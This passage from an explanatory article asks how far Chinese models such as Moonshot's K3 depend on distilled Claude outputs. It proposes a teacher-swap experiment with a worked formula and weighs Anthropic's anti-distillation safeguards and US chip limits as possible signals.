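To settle the dispute over a particular release, the developer would have to disclose which models wrote the prompts, answers and grades at each stage and how many tokens of each it used, and release the checkpoints from before and after each stage. In its launch announcement, Moonshot describes K3's architecture in some detail but doesn't say where the model's post-training data came from. Even full disclosure would leave a small uncertainty, because web pages used in pretraining now contain a good deal of text generated by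 closed models, as DeepSeek found with its own base model.

Disclosure alone can't show what would have happened without the teacher. Brand describes the experiment that could: keep the base model and the training stage the same, and change only the teacher. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers and another from the best open model's, and both would then go through identical reinforcement learning. The closed teacher's share of the improvement is:

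Share = ( score with closed teacher − score with open teacher ) / ( score with closed teacher − score before post-training )

Suppose the model scores 30 before post-training. After SFT, it scores 60 with the closed teacher and 50 with the open one, so a third of the 30-point gain comes from using the closed teacher instead of the open one. After reinforcement learning, the scores are 80 and 77, and that share falls to 3 of 50 points, or 6%. If Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, the real share should also fall. A third copy trained without a teacher would show how much of the gain depends on having any teacher. If a closed model wrote the problems, the experiment would also need a run with problems from another source.

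Brand doubts that anyone will publish this, because a Chinese laboratory would have to reveal how it got the data. But Anthropic could run a version itself, without needing permission, by training an open base model such as Olmo 3 on Claude's answers. The result might not hold for a model as large as K3, but it would be the first direct measurement.

A cruder test may already be under way. In October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The Chinese developers' next models should fall further behind if Claude's answers were the core of their progress, but the effect should be small or brief if the answers were one factor among several. A small effect wouldn't prove that Claude had never mattered, because developers can still use data they collected earlier or switch to open teachers. A large effect would be ambiguous too, because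 in mid-November the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could also slow the developers.
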